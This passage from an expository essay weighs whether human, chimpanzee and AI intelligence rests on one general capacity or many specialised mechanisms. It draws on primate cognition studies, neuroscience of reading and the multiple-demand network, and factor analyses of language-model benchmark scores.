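The link with attention and reasoning in mice is harder to explain by general damage, though mutations could also impair attention. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, raises another possibility in its introduction, that differences in simple associative learning might affect performance on many of the tasks researchers give to animals. Associative learning would then be a shared mechanism, but one very different from general reasoning.

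### Chimpanzees

In *Chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) Intelligence is Heritable* (2014), Hopkins, Russell and Schaeffer tested 99 chimpanzees on 13 tasks from the Primate Cognition Test Battery, which Esther Herrmann and colleagues had created to compare apes with small children. Nine tasks were about the physical world, such as remembering where food was, comparing quantities and using a tool. The other four were social, such as following a person's gaze.

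Language Log's *When half of a quarter is all, or at least mostly* reports that four components together accounted for 54.2 per cent of the variation in chimpanzees' test scores, and the largest for 23.6 per cent. The heritability of the largest component was 0.54, which means that genetic differences accounted for about half of the differences between chimpanzees on it, or roughly an eighth of the total variation in scores. The results were stable when Hopkins and colleagues retested 86 of the animals two years later.

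Whether these data contain a g factor depends partly on how researchers analyze them. Researchers can "rotate" the components, describing the same results along new axes so that each task depends mainly on one component. Rotation doesn't change how much of the variation the components explain together, but it tends to divide a general factor among several narrower ones. Burkart and colleagues report that the rotated results seemed to contain no general factor, while the unrotated ones did. They recommend the unrotated version for studies of g, although the data don't require it.

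A later study by Hopkins, Li and Roberts (2019), *More intelligent chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) have larger brains*, found that chimpanzees with higher general scores had, on average, larger brains, more grey matter and a thicker cortex. This makes it less likely that the scores reflect only mood or motivation on the day of testing. It doesn't show that a single mechanism is responsible, because a heavier load of harmful mutations could reduce both brain size and scores.

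Other studies of apes found no general factor (g). In 2010, Herrmann and colleagues analysed the test scores of 106 chimpanzees and 105 young children. They found two factors in the chimpanzees, three in the children, and no g in either. Since g is among the best-replicated findings about humans, its absence in the children suggests that the test battery is poor at detecting it.

Herrmann and Call (2012), in *Are there geniuses among the apes*, looked at how 23 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans did on eight kinds of non-social task, including tool use, causal reasoning and telling quantities apart. Ability seemed to come in clusters. Apes that were good in one area were not necessarily good in another, but a few did well across the tasks. Williams (2012) reports that people who knew the apes consistently ranked one of these few, Natasha, as the smartest. Herrmann told Williams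 that more tests might still reveal a general factor.

A sample of 23 is too small to show whether apes have a general factor. If two abilities truly correlate at 0.4, the measured correlation will fall between about 0 and 0.7 in 95 per cent of samples of that size. With 99 animals the range narrows to between 0.22 and 0.55. So Herrmann and Call could easily have missed a general factor as strong as the human one, and their result is weak evidence that apes lack it.

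### Differences between individuals and differences between species

All of these studies concern g, which describes differences between individuals of one species. Researchers write G for a factor that describes differences between species. To look for it, they give each species one score per ability and check whether species that do well in one ability also do well in others.

Tests of primates often do point to one capacity. In 2006 Robert Deaner and colleagues combined studies of 24 groups of primates on nine kinds of laboratory task, and found that great apes generally did better than other primates. In 2011 Simon Reader and colleagues searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of five behaviours in 62 primate species: innovation, social learning, tool use, deception, and extracting hidden food. One factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variation between species. Each study produced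 a measure of general ability, called G, and both measures correlate with brain size.

Burkart and colleagues see this as evidence against a mind made only of modules. If minds were built that way, each species should have modules suited to its own problems, and should do better than other species at some tasks and worse at others. Modules also need little brain tissue, so the abilities of such a mind shouldn't depend much on brain size. Arden and Zietsch reply that a larger or better-insulated brain could improve many separate abilities at once. They also warn against ranking species on one scale, since the abilities that serve an elephant well would serve a bat badly.

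Direct comparisons support G less well. *A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) analysed 17 tasks given to 99 animals from seven primate species and found neither g nor G. The paper also cites an experiment in which baboons and macaques took the same battery as the apes, and the differences between species depended on the kind of task. Burkart and colleagues answer that individual scores are noisy, and that a general difference is hard to see among species of similar ability.

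A general factor among members of the same species (g) doesn't imply one across species (G), or the reverse. People with long arms usually have long legs, but orangutans have longer arms than people and much shorter legs, so a correlation within a species can disappear or reverse between species. Conversely, if larger brains improved both memory and tool use, the two would rise together from species to species, even if they varied independently within each one. The two factors may also have different causes. Arden and Zietsch point out that harmful mutations could produce g but not G.

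In *The ten-million-year explosion* (2023), Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues nevertheless argue that G is g at the level of species. They cite a correlation of 0.918 between estimates of the two, and Burkart and colleagues have accepted this line of argument. But the correlation holds only for tasks on which scores vary widely, and even a perfect correlation would not prove that both factors have the same cause.

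### Can one scale hold both species?

Like an IQ score, a chimpanzee's g score only compares it with members of its own species. If a chimpanzee and a person each score two standard deviations above their species' average, their scores are equal, but that doesn't show which of them is better at anything. To compare them directly, researchers need tasks that measure the same ability in both species. Herrmann and colleagues found different factors in chimpanzees and children, which suggests that their tests may not do this.

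Human test scores also leave out whatever all humans have in common, because g describes only how people differ. Almost every child learns a language, for instance, so the capacity to do so could explain much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees and still contribute very little to g. Pothos and Widdows observe that research on test scores explains little about what makes human intelligence special.

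G looks more promising because it is meant to compare species, but Reader and colleagues calculated it for non-human primates from counts of reported behaviour, and nobody could sensibly count human tool use that way. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues extend the scale to extinct members of the genus *Homo*, but they estimate those scores from brain volume, using the relation between G and brain size in living primates. These estimates depend on an assumed relation between brain size and ability, so they are not independent evidence of how much ability the larger human brain added.

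## Is there one mechanism behind the many things humans can do?

The best-known argument for a common mechanism starts from the ability all humans share to master things their ancestors never encountered, whereas mental tests measure how individuals differ. If Anyone Builds It makes this argument with handaxes and nuclear reactors. More or less the same genes built the brains that made both. Natural selection cannot have produced a brain area for reactors, because no ancestor's survival depended on one, so whatever people used to invent them must already have existed for other reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that making handaxes and making reactors share some pattern.

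Most of these steps support the mechanistic claim. If genes can build a brain that designs reactors, physical processes are enough to produce the ability. Yudkowsky and Soares use the shared pattern mainly to argue that people could one day understand intelligence. Only the step about the missing reactor area bears on the unity claim. It rules out a mind with a separate evolved mechanism for every invention, but not a mind that combines a few reusable ones. With twenty mechanisms, a mind that used a different set of five for each kind of problem could handle 15,504 kinds.

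The premise that the brain stayed the same is also questionable, because the first handaxe makers were *Homo erectus*, whose brains were well below the modern average in size. A safer version of the argument starts from people alive today. Children whose grandparents were hunter-gatherers can learn nuclear physics at school, although nothing in their ancestry prepared them for it. How much accumulated culture contributed to building reactors is a separate question.

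### Reading

Reading is easier to study than reactors, because neuroscientists can watch one brain learn to do it. *The reading brain* (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026) dates the invention of writing to about 5,000 years ago and widespread literacy to only the past few hundred. Evolution had no time to produce a reading organ, yet literate people all use the same small region on the underside of the left hemisphere, the visual word form area. *The unique role of the visual word form area in reading* (Dehaene and Cohen, 2011) reports that the region's position varies by only a few millimetres, whether people read an alphabet or Chinese characters.

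Their explanation is neuronal recycling. Learning to read repurposes brain tissue that evolved to recognise objects and faces, without any genetic change. This tissue is sensitive to the places where lines meet, such as the T formed where one object hides the edge of another. The world's writing systems all use the same set of junctions, about as often as they occur in natural scenes. The region is also well connected to nearby language areas.

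Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned the brains of ten six-year-olds six or seven times each, starting before they could read. During the first months of school, responses to words appeared in the area where readers usually have them. Before that, the same spots had responded weakly to pictures of tools. They still did after the children learned to read, but they responded more strongly to words.

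Someone who believes in one mechanism can point out that the brain learns to read using tissue that did not evolve for reading, presumably in the same way that this tissue learns anything else. Dehaene and Cohen's theory requires no new form of learning. The location isn't fixed either, since the matching region in the right hemisphere can take over if a child's left one is damaged. Someone who believes in many mechanisms can answer that reading normally develops in one place because that place already has the right properties, and that writing systems had to adapt to it. Dehaene and Cohen explicitly reject the idea that a young child's brain can learn almost any regularity.

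Reading is therefore evidence against the view that the mind needs a new evolved mechanism for each skill, and against the view that any part of the brain can learn anything. It is less useful for explaining how people invented reactors, because children learn to recognise letters that somebody else invented.

### Evidence for a shared mechanism

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, performs the same basic operation everywhere. Its layers and narrow columns of connected cells are much the same from region to region. On this view, one patch handles sight and another hearing because they receive different signals. Experiments on ferrets lend the proposal some support. Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. Cells there became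 sensitive to the orientation of lines, as cells in the visual cortex are, and the animals could see with them, though less sharply than normal.

The cortex is only roughly uniform. The Human Connectome Project, a large brain-mapping effort, divides each hemisphere into 180 areas that differ in thickness, insulation, connections and activity. Similar circuits can do different jobs, just as identical computer chips can run different programs. Mice also have a layered cortex, so a common circuit cannot by itself explain why only humans build reactors.

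John Duncan, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues propose a more specific candidate, the multiple-demand network. This is a set of brain regions, mostly frontal and parietal, that become more active as a task gets harder, across a very wide range of tasks. Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, mapped it in 449 people. They compared a hard memory task with an easy one, hard reasoning about shapes and textures with easy reasoning, and mental arithmetic with listening to stories. Ten areas in each hemisphere formed a core that responded strongly in all three comparisons, and another seventeen surrounded it. Individual areas responded only modestly more to some tasks than to others. Cai, Taghia and Menon (2024), in *A multi-demand operating system underlying diverse cognitive tasks*, similarly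 found one brain state that recurred across seven tasks.

Brain scans can't always show whether two tasks share a mechanism. Dehaene and Cohen warn that two tasks can activate the same spot through separate circuits that lie close together or intermingle. Brain damage gives better evidence because it can show which parts a task needs. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* compared 227 patients who had damage to one side of the brain with 165 healthy people on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Only patients with frontal damage did worse. This fits poorly with Burkart and colleagues' description of the g factor as a property of the whole brain, but it doesn't support a role for the parietal part of the network either. Other studies, cited in *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information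 coding in the multiple demand network*, found that fluid intelligence declined more in patients who had lost more of the network, while damage to nearby language regions had no such effect.

Losing fluid intelligence can explain several other problems. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* describes earlier work on patients with frontal damage, Parkinson's disease or frontotemporal dementia. They did badly at sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning, but no worse than healthy people once the researchers allowed for fluid intelligence. Even after this adjustment, they did worse on multitasking tests, where people have to keep a main goal in mind while they pursue smaller ones. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) describes the same contrast between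 classical laboratory tests and a more lifelike task. So the common mechanism seems real, but it doesn't cover everything people need to organise their behaviour.

The network may not do most of the problem-solving itself, either. Assem and colleagues think it selects the components of a mental operation from other brain systems and assembles them. Such a mechanism needs specialized systems to draw on, and a modular mind could contain one.

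Monkeys may also have a version of the network. Mione, Prins and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque*, gave people and two macaques similar mazes to solve with eye movements. The active regions matched in several places, though the monkeys had one patch on the side of the frontal lobe where humans have several. Two monkeys is a very small sample, and their results differed from each other. But if further work confirms the match, the network is older than the split between humans and chimpanzees, and its existence alone cannot explain the gap between them.

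### Evidence for many mechanisms

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby are the best-known defenders of massive modularity, the strong form of the modular view. They argue that a purely general learner would have served our ancestors badly, because what counts as success differs between problems. For example, it is usually wise to feed a sibling but unwise to have children with one. A general learner would have to discover the danger of having children with a sibling by watching how such children fared, which would take years and do it serious harm. It would also face far more possible actions in any situation than it could try.

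Their main experimental evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must say which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a D on one side, there is a 3 on the other". Usually fewer than a quarter get it right. Most succeed when the cards stand for drinkers and the rule sets a minimum age for beer, although the logic is identical. Cosmides concluded that people have a mechanism for detecting cheats. In 2002 Valerie Stone and colleagues, including Cosmides and Tooby, described a brain-damaged patient who was much worse at spotting cheats than at spotting people who broke safety rules, again in puzzles with the same logic. However, Dan Sperber and colleagues had already shown that people also do better with rules that have nothing to do with cheating if the wording makes the right cards seem relevant.

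Damage to the word area produces an even more selective loss. Dehaene and Cohen describe patients who cannot name a single letter but can still identify faces, objects and even Arabic numerals. Nobody is born with a reading module, so a learned skill can evidently become separate enough to be lost on its own. Selective deficits therefore show that an adult brain contains specialised parts, but not that those parts evolved for the tasks they perform. The same caution applies to the patient who could not spot cheats.

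Cosmides and Tooby accept that humans can improvise, and think this ability comes from having many specialised mechanisms and ways of passing information between them. That could explain how humans can build reactors, but only if the mechanisms can exchange information about things none of them evolved to handle. The biggest gap in the modular view is an account of how they would do this.

### Could a theory of inference describe the common core?

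Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether there are unifying principles for choosing between hypotheses, or just a hundred different tools for different problems. They think computer science and probability theory have already supplied such principles, including minimum message length and the Solomonoff prior.

Minimum message length treats choosing a hypothesis as a compression problem: the best hypothesis is the one that gives the shortest total message when the sender has to state the hypothesis and then the data encoded with its help. Suppose a coin comes up heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. If the sender assumes a fair coin, reporting the tosses takes 1,000 bits. If the sender assumes that heads come up 90 per cent of the time, it takes about 469 bits, plus perhaps 10 to state the assumption, so the biased coin is the better hypothesis. With only ten tosses, nine of them heads, the message would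 take about 15 bits assuming the biased coin and 10 assuming the fair one, so the fair coin would be the better hypothesis. Blaming everything on a neighbour's witchcraft is a poor hypothesis by this measure because, although it sounds simple, it doesn't shorten the description of what happened.

The Solomonoff prior applies a similar idea to every computable hypothesis. It gives simpler hypotheses more weight, as Legg and Hutter's formula does with simpler environments, and evidence then raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it. The post *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that mathematics may allow only one way to implement some capabilities, and that anything that reasons correctly would implement probability theory.

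That may be true of the answers such a mind gives, but, like Legg and Hutter's definition, it leaves open how many mechanisms produce them. A bee's navigation and a bat's hearing could each come close to ideal inference through unrelated mechanisms. No computer can calculate Solomonoff's predictions exactly, so real minds need shortcuts, and a shortcut that works for faces may be useless for grammar.

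Even an ideal intelligent agent is not obviously a single mechanism. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* calls general intelligence compact if it is not a collection of many narrow problem-solvers, and denies that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is compact. A short formula describes AIXI, but for almost any narrow task, some of the hypotheses it uses are suited to that task.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a better argument when they ask, in passing, how a brain with only a hundred different tools manages to invent such tools. Something must produce them, and it could be a single mechanism even if the tools have little in common.

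### Armstrong's doubt

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, questions whether an efficient generalist is possible at all. He thinks humans are far from general and would be hopeless at predicting what a randomly chosen complicated program will do, though one reader replied that nothing with limited computing power could do that. He also points to AI's long record of success in narrow areas and failure in general ones, but he was writing years before today's chatbots. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, also questions whether humans are truly general.

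Armstrong illustrates his doubt with an invented model in which a mind has scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and its power is the product of the three. Suppose a mind scoring 10, 10 and 10 takes as much effort to build as one scoring 100, 5 and 5. The generalist has a power of 1,000 and the specialist 2,500, so anyone who wants power would do better to build the specialist.

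Armstrong's own answer is to network specialists together into a generalist. If a social specialist and a spatial specialist combined perfectly, the result would score 100, 100 and 5, with a power of 50,000. But he also considers that they might interfere with each other and reach only 21, 21 and 5, for a power of 2,205, which is less than either had alone. The generalist's power therefore depends on how well the specialists work together. He notes that computer scientists know how to combine several predictors of the same thing, but not how a program for social life should work with one that forecasts share prices. Someone planning an expedition like Columbus's has to divide time between charming royalty, inspecting ships and testing the crew, and a specialist in only one of these can't decide how much time each deserves.

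Wei Dai objected that if specialists were so efficient, evolution should have produced species to fill the hundreds of occupations that humans learn. Armstrong answered that most animal minds are extremely specialised, and that human societies took a long time to become powerful. He remains convinced that general intelligence is possible but has doubts about its efficiency.

Another reader suggested that the nearest thing to a general intelligence module might be one that acquires skills by producing specialised modules. This fits the case of reading fairly well, and it would explain how a brain develops its tools. An adult mind could then have many specialised modules, all produced by a single learning mechanism.

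### What would settle it?

Yudkowsky believes that humans have a central capability, but he concedes that programs became superhuman at Go without general AI, contrary to some serious predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *If Anyone Builds It* that a variant of the same method later broke records in chess. Nobody can tell how much two tasks have in common just from how hard they are for people.

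The LessWrong discussion *is general intelligence simple* contains a possible test. If one mechanism produces the many human abilities, an improvement in prediction should carry over from one domain to another much better than if many mechanisms produce them. One reader objected that a better mechanism for making skills would also help in many domains, and that even a simple intelligence needs specific knowledge for each. A better mechanism for coordinating other mechanisms would also help in many domains. Broad improvement would therefore be evidence of some shared component, but not of a single mechanism that solves the problems in every domain.

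Studying what people can still learn after brain damage would provide stronger evidence. If one mechanism solves every kind of problem and the rest is knowledge, damage to it should slow learning in every new subject, and no injury should block just one kind of subject, after accounting for lost senses and knowledge. If a coordinator relies on specialists, losing a specialist should block whatever depends on it, even if the coordinator is intact. Pure alexia cannot distinguish between these explanations because patients lose a skill they had already learned. A patient who could still learn a foreign legal system but made no progress with any new kind of spatial problem, despite normal sight and good teaching, would be evidence for a coordinator with specialists. If researchers tested hundreds of patients with damage in different places and found no such case, a single mechanism would become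 much more plausible.

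## Do AI systems show one general capacity or many?

Researchers can give the same tests to thousands of AI models, and several groups have used the results to look for an artificial counterpart of the g factor. Most of these models are large language models, which learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write programs and solve mathematical problems. The tests, called benchmarks, are fixed sets of tasks with a set way of scoring the answers.

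### A general factor in benchmark scores

Researchers apply the psychologists' method to a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. Researchers usually repeat the analysis on random numbers and keep only the components that are larger than those the random numbers produce.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Their twelve tests covered school mathematics, common sense, reading, and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. Scores on all the tests correlated positively with one another. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in typical studies of people.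 A general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation in scores. Part of the difference from people probably comes from the tests, which gave very consistent scores and did not require spatial thinking. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63.

Later studies found the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The first component explained 79.4 per cent in *One Capability or Many* (2026) and 90 per cent in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which covered only 19 models and five benchmarks. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto had reported nearly 80 per cent in their 2024 paper on observational scaling laws, which used a few such components to predict models' performance on other tasks. The lowest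 figure comes from *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The first component explained about half the variation in its more varied set of recent benchmarks.

These percentages are not strictly comparable. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, principal component analysis treats all variation as shared, including measurement error, whereas a factor model treats some of it as unshared. With twelve tests and an average correlation of 0.73, the first principal component must account for at least (1 + 11 × 0.73)/12, or 75 per cent, of the variation. In Ilić and Gignac's factor model of the same data, the general factor accounts for ten percentage points less.

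A dominant factor is not necessarily the only one. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme models of benchmark scores, one in which every benchmark measures its own unrelated ability and one in which a single ability explains everything the benchmarks share. Ilić and Gignac's data fit neither model, because the correlations were far from zero and a single factor fitted poorly. Ilić and Gignac had to add a second factor for knowledge and reading.

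*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports smaller groups of tests once the general component is removed. One group contains competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and the other contains school arithmetic and programming. Correlations between the two groups are strongly negative, down to −0.80, but this is weak evidence that models trade one kind of ability for the other, because subtracting a component that has positive weights on every test always leaves some negative correlations.

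A large component can reflect differences between the tests rather than between the models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found a component that accounted for 95.25 per cent of the variation in ten models' results on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The analysis appears to compare each model's results across tasks, rather than different models' results on the same task. If so, the result mainly shows that the same tasks are hard for all ten models, which can be true even if the models differ widely in ability.

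### Why bigger models complicate the result

Developers differ in how much computing power and data they can afford, and a model trained with more of both tends to do better at law and at arithmetic. These differences are enough to produce a general factor in scores across models, whether or not the two skills share a mechanism inside each model.

Suppose four small models each score 40 or 50 on law and 40 or 50 on arithmetic, with each combination occurring once. Four large models do the same with scores of 80 and 90. Among models of the same size, the correlation between law and arithmetic scores is zero. Across all eight models it is 0.94, and the first principal component accounts for 97 per cent of the variation. As in Thomson's model of the mind, the correlations are real even though there is no general capacity behind them.

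Release dates have a similar effect, because newer models have usually had more training. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different kinds. But one of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Epoch AI notes that this can produce high correlations even between benchmarks on which current models differ.

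Attempts to remove the confound have been partial. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* subtracts a steady trend over time and finds that all the correlations stay positive. This is evidence that release date isn't the whole explanation, but the method doesn't account for differences in size between models released in the same month. Ilić and Gignac found that the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training, which corresponds to less than a third of the variation in the factor. Training data might explain the rest, but the researchers lacked figures on it for enough models to test this.

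A better test would be to give several copies of a model extra training, each in a single domain, and measure the effect on the other domains. If training in programming reliably improved medical diagnosis and map reading, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared component than correlations alone.

### One ability, or many purchases?

Epoch AI contrasts two possible explanations of the general component, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

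The second component in Epoch's data slightly favours the contingent explanation. Models high on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer to finish office work, and comparatively bad at vision and the hardest mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, but this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

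This evidence is modest because the second component was only borderline significant and Epoch had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models. Epoch thinks the heavy spending on training material for particular industries may be better evidence, since a company that could raise one general ability would need less of it. But training on this material might also improve other skills, so the spending isn't conclusive either.

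Epoch suggests checking whether scores on a very unusual benchmark follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what was in the models' training data, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual for the models. Roitblat argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) that passing a test doesn't show whether the method was general, much as Chollet argued about chess programs. Passing forty tests doesn't show it either, although a general method is more plausible if nobody could have prepared the model for them.

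### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also compresses benchmark results into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Old benchmarks become too easy and new ones start out too hard, so no single test covers several years of progress. The index links them by estimating three things together: the capability of each model, the difficulty of each benchmark, and how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The expected score follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

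Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the benchmark's slope. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 should score 12 per cent, a model at 140 should score 50 per cent, and a model at 150 should score 88 per cent.

A single index value can therefore be consistent with very different test scores. Epoch AI's index puts a version of GPT-5 mini at about 142. The model scored 78 per cent on a mock mathematics competition and 19 per cent on FrontierMath, but FrontierMath is much harder, so the gap need not mean that the model's abilities are uneven. The index works less well when one model is better at mathematics and another at operating a computer, because its formula can treat that difference only as error.

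The scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so it makes sense to say that GPT-5 is 20 points higher, but not that it is 15 per cent more capable. OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) scores 142.7 and its o3 (April 2025) scores 147.1. In September 2026, Epoch put GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, at 167. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Small differences between scores mean little because the estimates are uncertain. For example, the 90 per cent interval for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5 and overlaps with that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose central value is 144.6.

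Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low general score even if it is very capable in its own domain, and that developers can train for particular benchmarks. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 could do as well at mathematics as expected of a model at 160, and worse at other things.

The index assumes a single dimension, so it can't be evidence for one. It would keep rising even if developers were improving forty separate skills and paying for each one.

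### The uneven profile of current systems

Comparing AI with people reveals another kind of unevenness, which comparisons between AI models tend to hide because similar models share the same weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose research-level problems most people could not begin to solve. But the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 62.7 per cent on unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which humans can solve.

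The second figure depends on the software around the model. It comes from a standard set-up the foundation uses to compare models. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another set-up, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The shortfall may therefore have come more from difficulty keeping track of a long session than from difficulty working out the rules of a game.

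OpenAI's launch page for Astra describes a similar weakness in programming. During long jobs, earlier models had to keep replacing their record of the work with a summary, which could lose details such as why an attempted fix had failed. In OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes and search its earlier messages. A human programmer would also forget things and take notes, but would learn from the job.

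*A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides AGI into ten equally weighted abilities, based largely on the hierarchy of human abilities that grew out of Carroll's work. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. Its most striking gap was in storing new long-term memories, where it scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues say that workarounds such as very long inputs mask this gap. By that standard, Astra's searchable notes make the model more useful but don't give it the missing ability.

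The total is a poor guide to what a system can do, because a system with full marks in nine of the ten abilities would score 90 per cent even if it could never remember a new colleague. The equal weights are also a choice, and anyone who thinks lasting memory matters more than mathematics could reasonably put GPT-5 well below 57 per cent.

### Strange intelligence

This problem of weights is central to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel. Like Legg and Hutter, they tie general intelligence to success across a wide range of goals and environments. This breadth comes in degrees, but along an enormous number of dimensions. One person could list the kinds of task, weight them and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, while someone else could use an equally plausible list and get a very different number.

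The choice of tests makes little difference when AI models are compared with each other. If tests correlate at 0.73, as they did in Ilić and Gignac's study, the average of any six will correlate at about 0.94 with the average of another six, so two people who chose different tests would rank the models in nearly the same order. But this holds only for tests and systems like those in the sample. It is no reason to expect an agreed ranking of a language model, a chimpanzee and a person, whose strengths follow different patterns, and the arguments from chimpanzees to AI depend on such a ranking.

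Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", meaning that AI combines abilities and blind spots in ways that people don't. Their main example is image recognition. Researchers can make a normally reliable program mislabel a picture by altering it too slightly for anyone to notice. Later experiments found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people miss, although critics had taken the errors as proof that such programs understand nothing. People have blind spots too, and nobody concludes from optical illusions that humans lack general intelligence.

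The argument succeeds against dismissing a system because of one absurd mistake, but it is weaker against a long list of mistakes. If general intelligence is breadth, every kind of task that a system reliably fails reduces its breadth, and enough such failures would show that the system is narrow.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to keep having weaknesses relative to humans for as long as its design differs from the brain's. They therefore think that systems with superhuman strengths and some remaining deficits are much more likely than a superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything. Different designs are likely to produce different profiles of abilities, but a system with a strange profile could still exceed humans in every ability. Whether any human advantages last depends on how fast developers fix AI's remaining weaknesses.

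### How realists and pluralists read the same results

Oldenburg and colleagues argue that many disputes about AI come from the assumptions people bring to results like these. Realists, who believe in one universal capacity, see steady improvement across many tasks as progress towards it. Pluralists, who believe in many capacities, suspect that developers have become good at passing human-made tests. For the realist reading, they cite *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues took GPT-4's competence in many domains as a sign of early general intelligence. For the pluralist reading, they cite Melanie Mitchell, who borrowed a joke about claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

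The two sides also disagree about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. A realist may see a real leap in reasoning, while a pluralist may attribute the leap to the scoring. Suppose a model gets credit for a sum only if all five digits of its answer are right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it will solve 3 per cent of the sums. At 80 per cent per digit it will solve 33 per cent, and at 95 per cent it will solve 77 per cent. Steady improvement on single digits then looks like a jump in the ability to add. Data can resolve this particular disagreement, since researchers can score the digits separately.

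Failures are harder to agree on. Bubeck and colleagues attributed GPT-4's poor planning to a missing component that engineers could add. Pluralists tend to see such failures as signs that matching patterns in text is fundamentally different from the thinking of a creature with a body. That view becomes harder to defend each time a newer model succeeds where an older one failed, but a pluralist can answer that developers have added one more skill. This answer is informative only if pluralists also predict which skills will not improve without separate work.

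Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge an awkward consequence of pluralism. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence in its own terms, desert ants, octopuses and people are all intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Pluralists would do better to ask about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents. A researcher can also take an intermediate position, such as believing in one underlying process but testing each domain separately because no good universal test exists.

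Oldenburg and colleagues associate realists with fear of a superintelligent agent that pursues its goals across all domains, and with regulation based on how capable a model is. Pluralists worry more about particular uses, such as biased software in criminal courts, and prefer rules for each application. Their example of the pluralist approach is the European Union's AI Act, because it sorts systems by where people use them. But the Act also places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

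These positions on risk don't follow strictly from the views about intelligence. A system with separate skills in hacking, persuasion and planning could be dangerous to people who had no defence against the combination, even if the skills shared no mechanism. Someone who believes in a single capacity can still think biased court software is the more urgent problem.

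## How do human and chimpanzee brains differ?

People who argue from chimpanzees to AI treat the human brain as a larger version of the chimpanzee's. It is certainly larger, with an average volume of about 1,350 ml and a range of roughly 1,000 to 1,700 ml in most adults. Chimpanzee braincases average 405 ml and range from about 300 to 500 ml. Even a small human brain is about twice the size of a large chimpanzee brain.

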